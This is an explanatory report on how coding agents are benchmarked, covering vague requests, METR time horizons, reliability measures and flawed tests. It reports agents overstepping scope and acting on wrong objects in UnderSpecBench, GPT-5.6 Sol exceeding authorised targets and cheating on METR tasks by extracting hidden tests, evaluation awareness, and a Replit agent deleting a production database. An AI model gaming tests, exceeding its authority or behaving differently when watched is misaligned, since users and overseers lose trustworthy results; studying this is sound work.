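King and Flanigan tested GPT-5 on the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, replacing each with an opening message based on its title that left out the critical details. Llama 3.3 70B played a user who had the full issue and an assigned personality but could not see or run the code. Each agent had up to 100 steps. The table shows the share of tasks resolved in three harnesses: unmodified OpenHands, a version of OpenHands designed to ask about ambiguities, and the researchers' own agent, which lists the facts it needs and questions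 the user to fill them in.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenHands designed to ask | Fact-listing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder (30B) | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

GPT-5 in an ordinary harness, starting from a vague message with a user available, resolved fewer than half the tasks. OpenAI's 74.9% came from a different setup, so comparing the two figures gives only a rough idea of how much the missing detail lowers the score. The comparison is fairer within this experiment, where changing how the agent sought information raised GPT-5's result by 10.5 points and that of the cheaper GPT-5-mini by 24.5. For each model, the harness that asked the most questions about the problem also solved the most tasks. GPT-5 exchanged about as many messages with the user in plain OpenHands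 as in the researchers' agent, so the number of messages alone does not explain the improvement.

King and Flanigan also found that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5-mini on the simpler problems, in some cases because it asked unnecessary questions or failed to follow up on a missing detail.

### A more demanding user

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user who is harder to satisfy. Its 75 tasks come in equal parts from SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and SWE Atlas, a set of code-restructuring tasks. Another language model plays the user, which is modelled on the most common type in a collection of real sessions, a senior developer who writes short, casual messages and cares about exact details. The simulated user opens with a vague request, runs its own commands to inspect the agent's work, and reveals the remaining requirements one at a time. The original tests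 still determine whether the final code is correct.

| Model | Resolved, complete request | Resolved, demanding user | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | $5.09 → $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | $2.78 → $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | $2.55 → $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | $2.96 → $6.10 |

The agents mostly found out what the user wanted, and their losses came after that. The strongest models started well from the vague opening. On a task about importing authors into Open Library, GPT-5.5's first plan covered 96 of 100 points on a checklist of the task's goals, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's covered 19. By the end, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average.

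GPT-5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs, sometimes giving a run more than one label. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels, and misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were for requirements the simulated user had never mentioned, which is a fault in the test.

The researchers also tested a cooperative simulated user, who explained the requirements when asked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each resolved 29.3% of tasks with this user, compared with 25.3% and 22.7% when the same model played the demanding user. Both models still scored far below their results with a complete request, so a cooperative user did not fully make up for a vague initial request. The comparison is noisy, because the researchers ran the complete-request version only once, and changing the model that played the demanding user raised Claude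 Opus 4.8's score from 22.7% to 30.7%.

Raghavendra and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated users were more cooperative than real people, which made agents look better than they were. *SWE-Together* (2026) addresses this by basing its simulated users' corrections on those in recorded sessions between real developers and agents. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) turns existing benchmarks into conversations in which the user's replies depend on what the agent asks.

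### When a wrong guess changes a live system

A wrong guess about code usually means some rework for the developer, but a wrong guess in operations work, such as deleting servers or rolling back releases, can do irreversible damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench for incomplete operations requests. Its 69 tasks are based on security flaws, the behaviour of real tools, or documented incidents such as GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

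Each task has one correct action, but the wording of the request varies in three ways: how clearly it states the action (four levels), how clearly it identifies the target (four levels), and whether it concerns a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. This gives 32 versions of each task and 2,208 requests in all. The clearest requests name the exact target, while the vaguest might refer to "the old one" when several candidates fit, as in the server example.

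The agents worked in isolated containers with approval prompts switched off. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run and recorded whether the agent had done the right thing, touched the wrong object or gone further than necessary. The last two count as overstepping, even if the agent also completed the task. When the agent did nothing, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or only an analysis of the task.

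| Agent and model | Only the right action | Overstepped | Asked | Refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% | 12.6% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% | 7.0% |

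The remaining runs presumably ended without an informative message. Ji and colleagues conclude that vague requests mainly make agents guess. Their headline result is that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, as in the table.

How clearly the request identified the target mattered most. When the request named the exact object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted did only the right thing. At the vaguest level, the figure fell to 8.6%, and in 75.1% of those runs the agent acted on a wrong object. Agents usually picked a plausible candidate from what they could see and went ahead. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, with correct runs falling from 50.9% to 29.4%. When a request has to be short, the target is therefore the most useful detail to include.

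The potential for damage made almost no difference to whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, where mistakes spread furthest, and refused in 0.5% and 1.0% respectively. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and monitoring tasks and 59.8% on deployment and traffic tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the other seven categories.

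The harness influenced whether a hesitant agent asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, where it tended to produce an analysis and stop. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking a more prominent option. Nobody answered the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of those runs would have succeeded with answers.

These rates don't predict what would happen in a company that requires approval for risky commands. Most of the models were small, and the researchers emulated some of the larger services. But the tests do match the conditions of an agent left to do an operations task unsupervised.

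### The cost of a question

In the table above, DeepSeek V4 in OpenCode asked least, completed the most tasks correctly and overstepped most often. It acted in 83% of runs and almost never interrupted the user, so a customer counting interventions would probably call it the most autonomous of the five agents. The two agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 asked far more, did less and overstepped less.

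Benchmarks that score only completed tasks favour agents that don't ask questions. On SWE-bench, an agent gets no credit for asking, but it sometimes passes the tests by guessing. Developers who train or tune agents on such scores therefore have a reason to suppress questions, even useful ones.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 to 1 and must ask for clarification if the rating is at or above a threshold. A rating of 0 means that the request determines every detail, and 0.5 means that it leaves open a choice on which the user probably has a preference. Lowering the threshold produces more interruptions and fewer wrong guesses.

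The best threshold for asking depends on how much a mistake would set the developer back. In principle, an agent should ask when the chance of guessing wrong, multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess, exceeds the loss from asking. Suppose the two repairs to `/import` are equally likely to be what the developer wants, and a wrong guess takes 20 minutes to notice and redo. Guessing then loses ten minutes on average. Asking is better if the developer can answer in two minutes, but not if the question sits unread until morning, so an agent working overnight should choose a repair, state its assumption and continue. With the old servers, a wrong guess might mean three days of restoring customer data. At the same even odds, the average loss is a day and a half, so the agent should ask and wait until morning.

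A fixed limit on questions can't handle both cases. The GPT-6.2 guide's advice to stop before destructive or irreversible actions comes closer because it ties the decision to the consequences, which the agents in UnderSpecBench hardly did on their own. Products can also make questions less disruptive by letting the agent work on other things while it waits, as Codex does. Ji and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important limits outside the model as well, so that the operating system blocks a dangerous command or requires confirmation even if the agent has misjudged it.

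### Overstepping on a clear task

An agent may also exceed its scope when the request is clear but the permitted methods don't work. In 2026, agents under test acted outside their authorised scope on real systems. OpenAI responded with an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, and published the results when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. In that evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

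OpenAI ran this test on its own models and gave no comparable figure for any competitor's. The result appears to correspond to a line in its table for a version of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The 48% is therefore weak evidence of how often GPT-5.6 Sol would overstep while fixing an ordinary bug. The zero doesn't rule out failures either, because a model that passes 100 trials without one could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3%.

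OpenAI also ran a simulation closer to everyday coding, based on more than 54,000 of its internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller improvement than the fall from 48% to zero suggests. Newer models have not always improved, since OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

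The GPT-6 Astra system card also lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of the alignment results. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary work. Because the scope test sets an authorised target, it can't show what GPT-6 Astra would do with an instruction like "clean up the old servers", where the agent first has to work out what the user has authorised.

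## How the length of tasks and the reliability of success are measured

Premise 3 of the argument for GitHub's claim was that the benchmark's tasks are as long and as hard as the work GPT-5 is claimed to do, and that an agent which succeeds once will succeed again. SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence for either point, because most of its tasks are short and its leaderboard shows one run per task. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do, has measured task length much more directly. The most thorough work on repeatability has tested agents other than coding agents, such as customer-service assistants.

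### Three senses of "complex"

GitHub used "complex coding tasks" and "large implementations" almost interchangeably. A task can be complex because it would take a skilled person a long time, because it requires changing a lot of code, or because it is hard to think through.

Renaming a function that 300 files use is a large change, but a programmer can do it in a minute with a code editor and little thought. If a web server occasionally saves a record twice because two requests arrive at the same instant, the fix might be a single line, but finding it could take an expert two days of thought. Converting 200 old web forms to a new layout by hand might take weeks, although each form is easy.

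Benchmarks measure the size of a code change by counting lines and files. METR measures the length of a task by timing people as they do it. There is no accepted unit for how hard a task is to think through, so researchers usually infer this from how long people take or how often models fail.

METR tries not to count repetition as length. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could split the work between them. By this rule, the 200 web forms are also a short task. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

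A longer task is not always harder for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for the models hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose time horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold.

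### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes skilled humans. METR estimates it in five steps.

1. METR assembles the tasks. The suite it has used since January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right.
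2. It times people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so one very slow worker distorts it less than an ordinary average.) Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. It runs the agent. METR chooses a harness, adjusts it on a separate set of practice tasks, and then gives the agent six independent attempts at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. The earlier measurements covered in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* used about eight attempts.
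4. It fits a curve. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. Taking the logarithm means that every doubling of length counts equally, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.
5. It reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has a simple formula. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *H* is the 50% horizon, then

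ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log₂(*H* / *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in units called logits. It falls by *b* logits each time the task doubles in length. When *t* equals *H*, the right side is zero, so the odds are even and *p* is 50%.

### The curve for GPT-5

GPT-5, the model in GitHub's claim, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes both figures from METR's report on the model. These two figures are enough to reconstruct the curve.

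An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. GPT-5's log-odds of success therefore fall by 1.39 logits as tasks lengthen from 25 minutes to 137. That is a factor of 5.5, or 2.45 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 / 2.45, about 0.57 logits per doubling. Putting this slope and the 137 minutes back into the formula gives the predicted chance of success for a task of any length.

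| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

A "large implementation" that would take an engineer a working day falls in the last row, so when GitHub made its claim, METR's best estimate implied that GPT-5 would finish about one in four such tasks, even with complete instructions.

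The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to the larger suite, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, with an interval of 117 to 480, although the model had not changed. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs. If the slope had stayed the same, the longer horizon would imply about a 34% chance of success on an eight-hour task. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed its published values again.

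A horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work alone. METR rejects that reading because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the 50% success rate is an average across two-hour tasks, and its chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

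The curve is least trustworthy at its ends. A 99% horizon would be useful to anyone who leaves an agent unsupervised, and the formula gives one. Odds of 99 to 1 are 4.6 logits, or 8.1 doublings below 137 minutes, which is about 29 seconds. That number comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. METR declines to publish 99% figures because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and because a few broken tasks would dominate the result. (If one task in 50 rejects correct answers, no agent can reach 99%.) Fithian's flat stretch is another reason for doubt, because a straight line in the logarithm of time fits badly at the lengths where a high-reliability figure for a model like GPT-5 would fall. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but that forecast doesn't establish how long those horizons are.

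### What METR tells its agents

METR generally gives its human workers and its agents the same instructions, and writes them to be complete so that the comparison is fair to both. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longer tasks. The agent must write functions that process payments and catch duplicates when transactions arrive out of order from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people spent an average of 23 hours 37 minutes on the task.

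A developer who wanted that payment system from a coding agent would have to write the 3,000 words first, or accept the agent's guesses on the many edge cases they cover. The time horizon therefore tests minimal prompting in the sense that nobody prescribes the steps or intervenes. It does not measure how well models handle requests that leave out information, which lowered every model's score in RealSWE.

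The people METR times also know nothing about a task beforehand. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need. A developer who knows the project would finish sooner, so a task they expect to take two hours may be much longer on METR's scale.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work. Its original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and its later work found that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the output as a whole instead of running automatic checks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin bases his criticism on METR's own list of differences from real work. The tasks involve no other agents, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes seldom have consequences. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the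 tasks, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its headline. The models in that comparison date from early 2025 or before, so the 30% doesn't show what current models can do. His objection to the measure itself has held up better, because although the tasks have grown longer, METR's suite still consisted until late 2026 of well-specified work that a program could score.

In his November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. For comparison, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's suite in August 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without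 help.

Naam puts the gap between benchmark and workplace at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Those ratios are less certain than the 9 and 16 minutes, because the horizons he uses for current models are projected from a general capability index and have not been measured by METR. Part of the gap also arises because the two measures time different people. Naam notes an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the general programmers whose times METR uses, and company researchers are specialists in their own code. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times, which fits the finding that agents do worse on messy work.

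### The readings for 2026 models

By early 2026 the strongest models were solving nearly all of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, though she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that forecast already looked much too low. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours" and warned that its task suite gives unreliable measurements above that length.

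The ceiling exists because METR can only find the length at which a model fails half the time if it has tasks on which the model often fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for five of those. Once a model solves most of these long tasks, the few it still fails determine where the curve crosses 50%, and an error in one estimated human time can move the result by hours. David Rein of METR stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

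Another weakness appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose result depended on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. In its June report, METR (2026) describes one run in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and another in which it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had run in its basic harness.

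| How METR counts a cheating attempt | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, so the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three measurements robust. Based on the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI shared, it concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review the post, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

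For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone, the 11.3-hour figure is the most relevant of the three, because a payment system that passes its tests only because the agent found the expected answers is a failure for the customer. The figure may well understate what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done honestly, since a model that takes a shortcut might have succeeded without it. METR caught these attempts with automatic searches followed by human review, and few customers will inspect an agent's work that closely. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact phrasing of the task can change how often a model cheats, so a developer's standing instructions might reduce cheating.

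On 20 November METR published new results on abilities relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these abilities as improving quickly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR had added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than any in the original suite. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

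Neither exercise is a coding task, but software work involves similar decisions, such as which design to choose or whether a feature is worth building, and hidden tests cannot show which choice is right. MIT Technology Review's explanation is that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts, works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and maths. If so, a long horizon on checkable tasks is a poor guide to performance on tasks that are complex mainly because they are hard to think through.

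### Whether one success will be repeated

Two agents with the same resolution rate, which is an average over tasks, can differ greatly in how reliably they repeat their successes. In 2024, Yao and colleagues published τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on jobs such as changing a flight booking. It introduced a measure called pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

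An agent's pass^k depends on how its successes are spread across tasks, so it can't be calculated from the average score alone. If an agent has a 75% chance of resolving each task, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. If it always passes half the tasks and passes the other half 50% of the time, its average is still 75%, but it succeeds on all three runs for every task in the first half and one in eight of the rest. That gives 50% + 6.25%, or about 56%.

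| How a 75% average arises | All 3 runs pass | All 10 runs pass | At least 1 of 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task passes 75% of the time | 42% | 6% | 98% |
| Half always pass, half pass 50% of the time | 56% | 50% | 94% |
| Three quarters always pass, one quarter never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Pass^k always lies between the average success rate raised to the power *k* and the average success rate itself. OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified therefore means that its three-run success rate could be anywhere from 42% to 74.9%, and nobody can narrow that range without rerunning the tasks.

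The agent in the first row is the most frustrating to rely on, because it may fail at a task it did well the day before. Retries help it the most, provided that somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. They don't help the agent in the last row, but a developer can learn which tasks not to give it.

The 42% figure does apply when a developer hands over three different tasks picked at random, because the chance that all three succeed is 0.75 cubed however the failures are spread. Pass^k matters when the same job recurs, as in a nightly routine, and when a developer wants to know whether one success on a task predicts another.

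Estimating pass^k requires several attempts per task. If an agent passes a task in four of METR's six runs, four of the 20 possible sets of three runs contain only successes, so the estimated chance that three runs all succeed is 4 / 20, or 20%. Cubing the observed success rate of 4 / 6 would give about 30%, but this overstates the chance on average because it treats the success rate of a lucky sample as the true rate.

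METR's result for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours shows how much the spread of success rates across tasks can matter. If GPT-5 passed the tasks with mixed results half the time, its average success rate over the three groups would be 50%. Its chance of passing a task in all three runs would then be 37.5%, whereas cubing the average gives 12.5%. Most of its failures at that length were on tasks it never solved, which more attempts would not have fixed.

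Liu and Han's reruns of SWE-bench's hardest tasks, in which a median of 13% of tasks changed outcome, can be read in the same way. The share of tasks that an agent passes on both of two runs equals its average score minus half the share whose outcome changes. An agent that averages 80% and changes on 13% would therefore pass 73.5% of tasks both times, compared with the 64% predicted by squaring its average. Results on these repairs are thus more repeatable than squaring implies, but total scores can still hide how repeatable they are. For example, Claude Code's totals with Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly constant, but they don't show whether it solved the same tasks each time.

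### Twelve measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, including Arvind Narayanan, try to measure reliability separately from capability. They borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failure is dangerous. Engineers in those fields ask whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, gives warning of failure and limits the damage when it fails. The researchers turned these four concerns into twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1.

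| Concern | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| Consistency | Kinds of action | How similar the mix of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
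| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy when data fields change name, order or format, relative to normal |
| Robustness | Wording | Accuracy on paraphrased requests, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a success carries higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close each confidence rating is to the actual outcome |
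| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency measures how steady an agent's results are, separately from how capable it is. If an agent passes a task on a share *p* of its runs, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². Five passes out of five score 1, and so do five failures. Four passes out of five score 0.36, and an even split scores 0. The three agents in the 75% table would get 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Pass^k is higher for agents that are more capable and for agents that are more consistent. A buyer needs the average score alongside outcome consistency, because an agent that fails every run also gets a perfect consistency score.

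Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also gave the agents five paraphrases of every request, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats of data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

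Over the 24 months, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. The gains in reliability were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways and don't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

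Most models coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but paraphrasing affected them more. Sensitivity to wording varied a good deal between models, and the latest ones showed modest improvement. An agent that fixes `kernS` from one bug report might therefore not fix it from another that says the same thing differently. Kim and colleagues found that a casual rewriting barely changed coding agents' average performance, and the kind of task may explain the difference. Both results compare averages, however. If a new wording turns ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the average stays the same, but a user with one of the first ten tasks now gets a failure.

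Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. For unattended work, discrimination is probably more valuable than calibration. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a developer choose which results to check.

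Recent models also broke fewer rules. In τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. They cite a case in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. A resolution rate also hides severity, because it counts a deleted database and a misspelt log message each as one failed task.

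The study used no coding benchmark, so its results apply to coding agents only by analogy. Automatic tests may also make coding agents more consistent, because an agent that can run the existing tests can notice a bad attempt. The study used one harness per benchmark, a language model judged the safety violations, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures and averages is partly subjective. Faulty tasks also distort such measures. Nearly every agent scored better on predictability on the cleaned τ-bench set than on the full one, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Applying the same measures to SWE-bench would raise a similar problem, because Aggarwal and Hu found unfair tests there.

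Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability from an agent when people are less involved in its work. They think coding assistants became popular despite their inconsistency because a developer reviews the output before it takes effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. A developer who gives such an agent ten varied tasks every night will find at least one failure on about two mornings in three. If the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes, the developer has to check all ten.

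## Whether passing the tests means the work is finished

Premise 4 of the argument for GitHub's claim was that work which passes a benchmark's tests is acceptable work. People who call a coding task finished may have any of three standards in mind:

- The code passes the hidden tests.
- A maintainer of the project would accept the code as it stands.
- Someone can still extend the code months later without first rewriting it.

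SWE-bench checks only whether the code passes hidden tests. Satisfying a maintainer is usually a stricter standard, though not always, since a maintainer may be happy with code that fails a badly written test.

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a small change that passes and still falls short. The task comes from `jsonschema`, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent must send them all through one new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function. With shortened messages, that looks like this:

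```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Use it only with old tools.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest straight to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only with old tools.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, so both pass a test of the program's output, but the model's version fails one of the maintainer's requirements for merging. If someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the maintainer's version will write the whole message there, while the model's version will write only the first line there and still print the second on the screen.

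A reviewer could correct this in a minute or two. A less strict maintainer might merge the patch and tidy it up afterwards, so whether a change is finished depends partly on who maintains the project.

### Tests that err in both directions

Automatic tests can give two kinds of wrong result. A false negative is a correct solution that fails, for example because the test requires an exact error message that the task never specified. A false positive is a wrong solution that passes, usually because the tests cover too little. If the only test for `kernS` called it on `(2*x)/(x-1)`, an agent could pass by returning the right answer for that one input without fixing the crash for any others.

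In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every task correctly but failed all the flawed tests would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some of the problems in training. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so the merged fixes are public too. A model trained on a fix can reproduce it without working out the repair, so its score may overstate its skill, whereas unfair tests lower the score. The effect of this exposure is hard to measure because that would require an otherwise identical model that had never seen the fixes.

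A task can have both faults. A competent engineer would almost certainly fail the scikit-learn test, but a model that had memorized the maintainers' exact warning would pass it. Passing an unfair test may therefore be better evidence of memory than of skill.

The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI audited only tasks that models often failed. An audit of this kind would also miss most false positives, because tasks whose tests accept wrong code tend to be ones that models pass.

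In July 2026 OpenAI judged about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro to be broken. Aggarwal and Hu's automated judges flagged a similar share, 35%, of tasks in the same benchmark, although the two checks may not have flagged the same tasks. The detail that the benchmark's builders had added to the requests was evidently not enough.

How much each kind of error matters depends on the score. Let *s* be the share of tasks that an agent passes, *a* the share of passing solutions that a maintainer would refuse, and *b* the share of failing solutions that a maintainer would accept. The share of acceptable work is then

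*s* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*) × *b*

The table applies this to GPT-5's 74.9%. The values of *a* and *b* are illustrations, not measurements.

| Passing work refused (*a*) | Failing work acceptable (*b*) | Acceptable work overall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 74.9% |
| 25% | 10% | 58.7% |
| 50% | 30% | 45.0% |
| 50% | 10% | 40.0% |

The errors in the top row cancel out because GPT-5 passed about three tasks for every one it failed. At that pass rate, a given error rate among the passes counts about three times as much as the same rate among the failures. The share of passing work that a maintainer would refuse is therefore the number that matters most for premise 4.

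### How FrontierCode grades a patch

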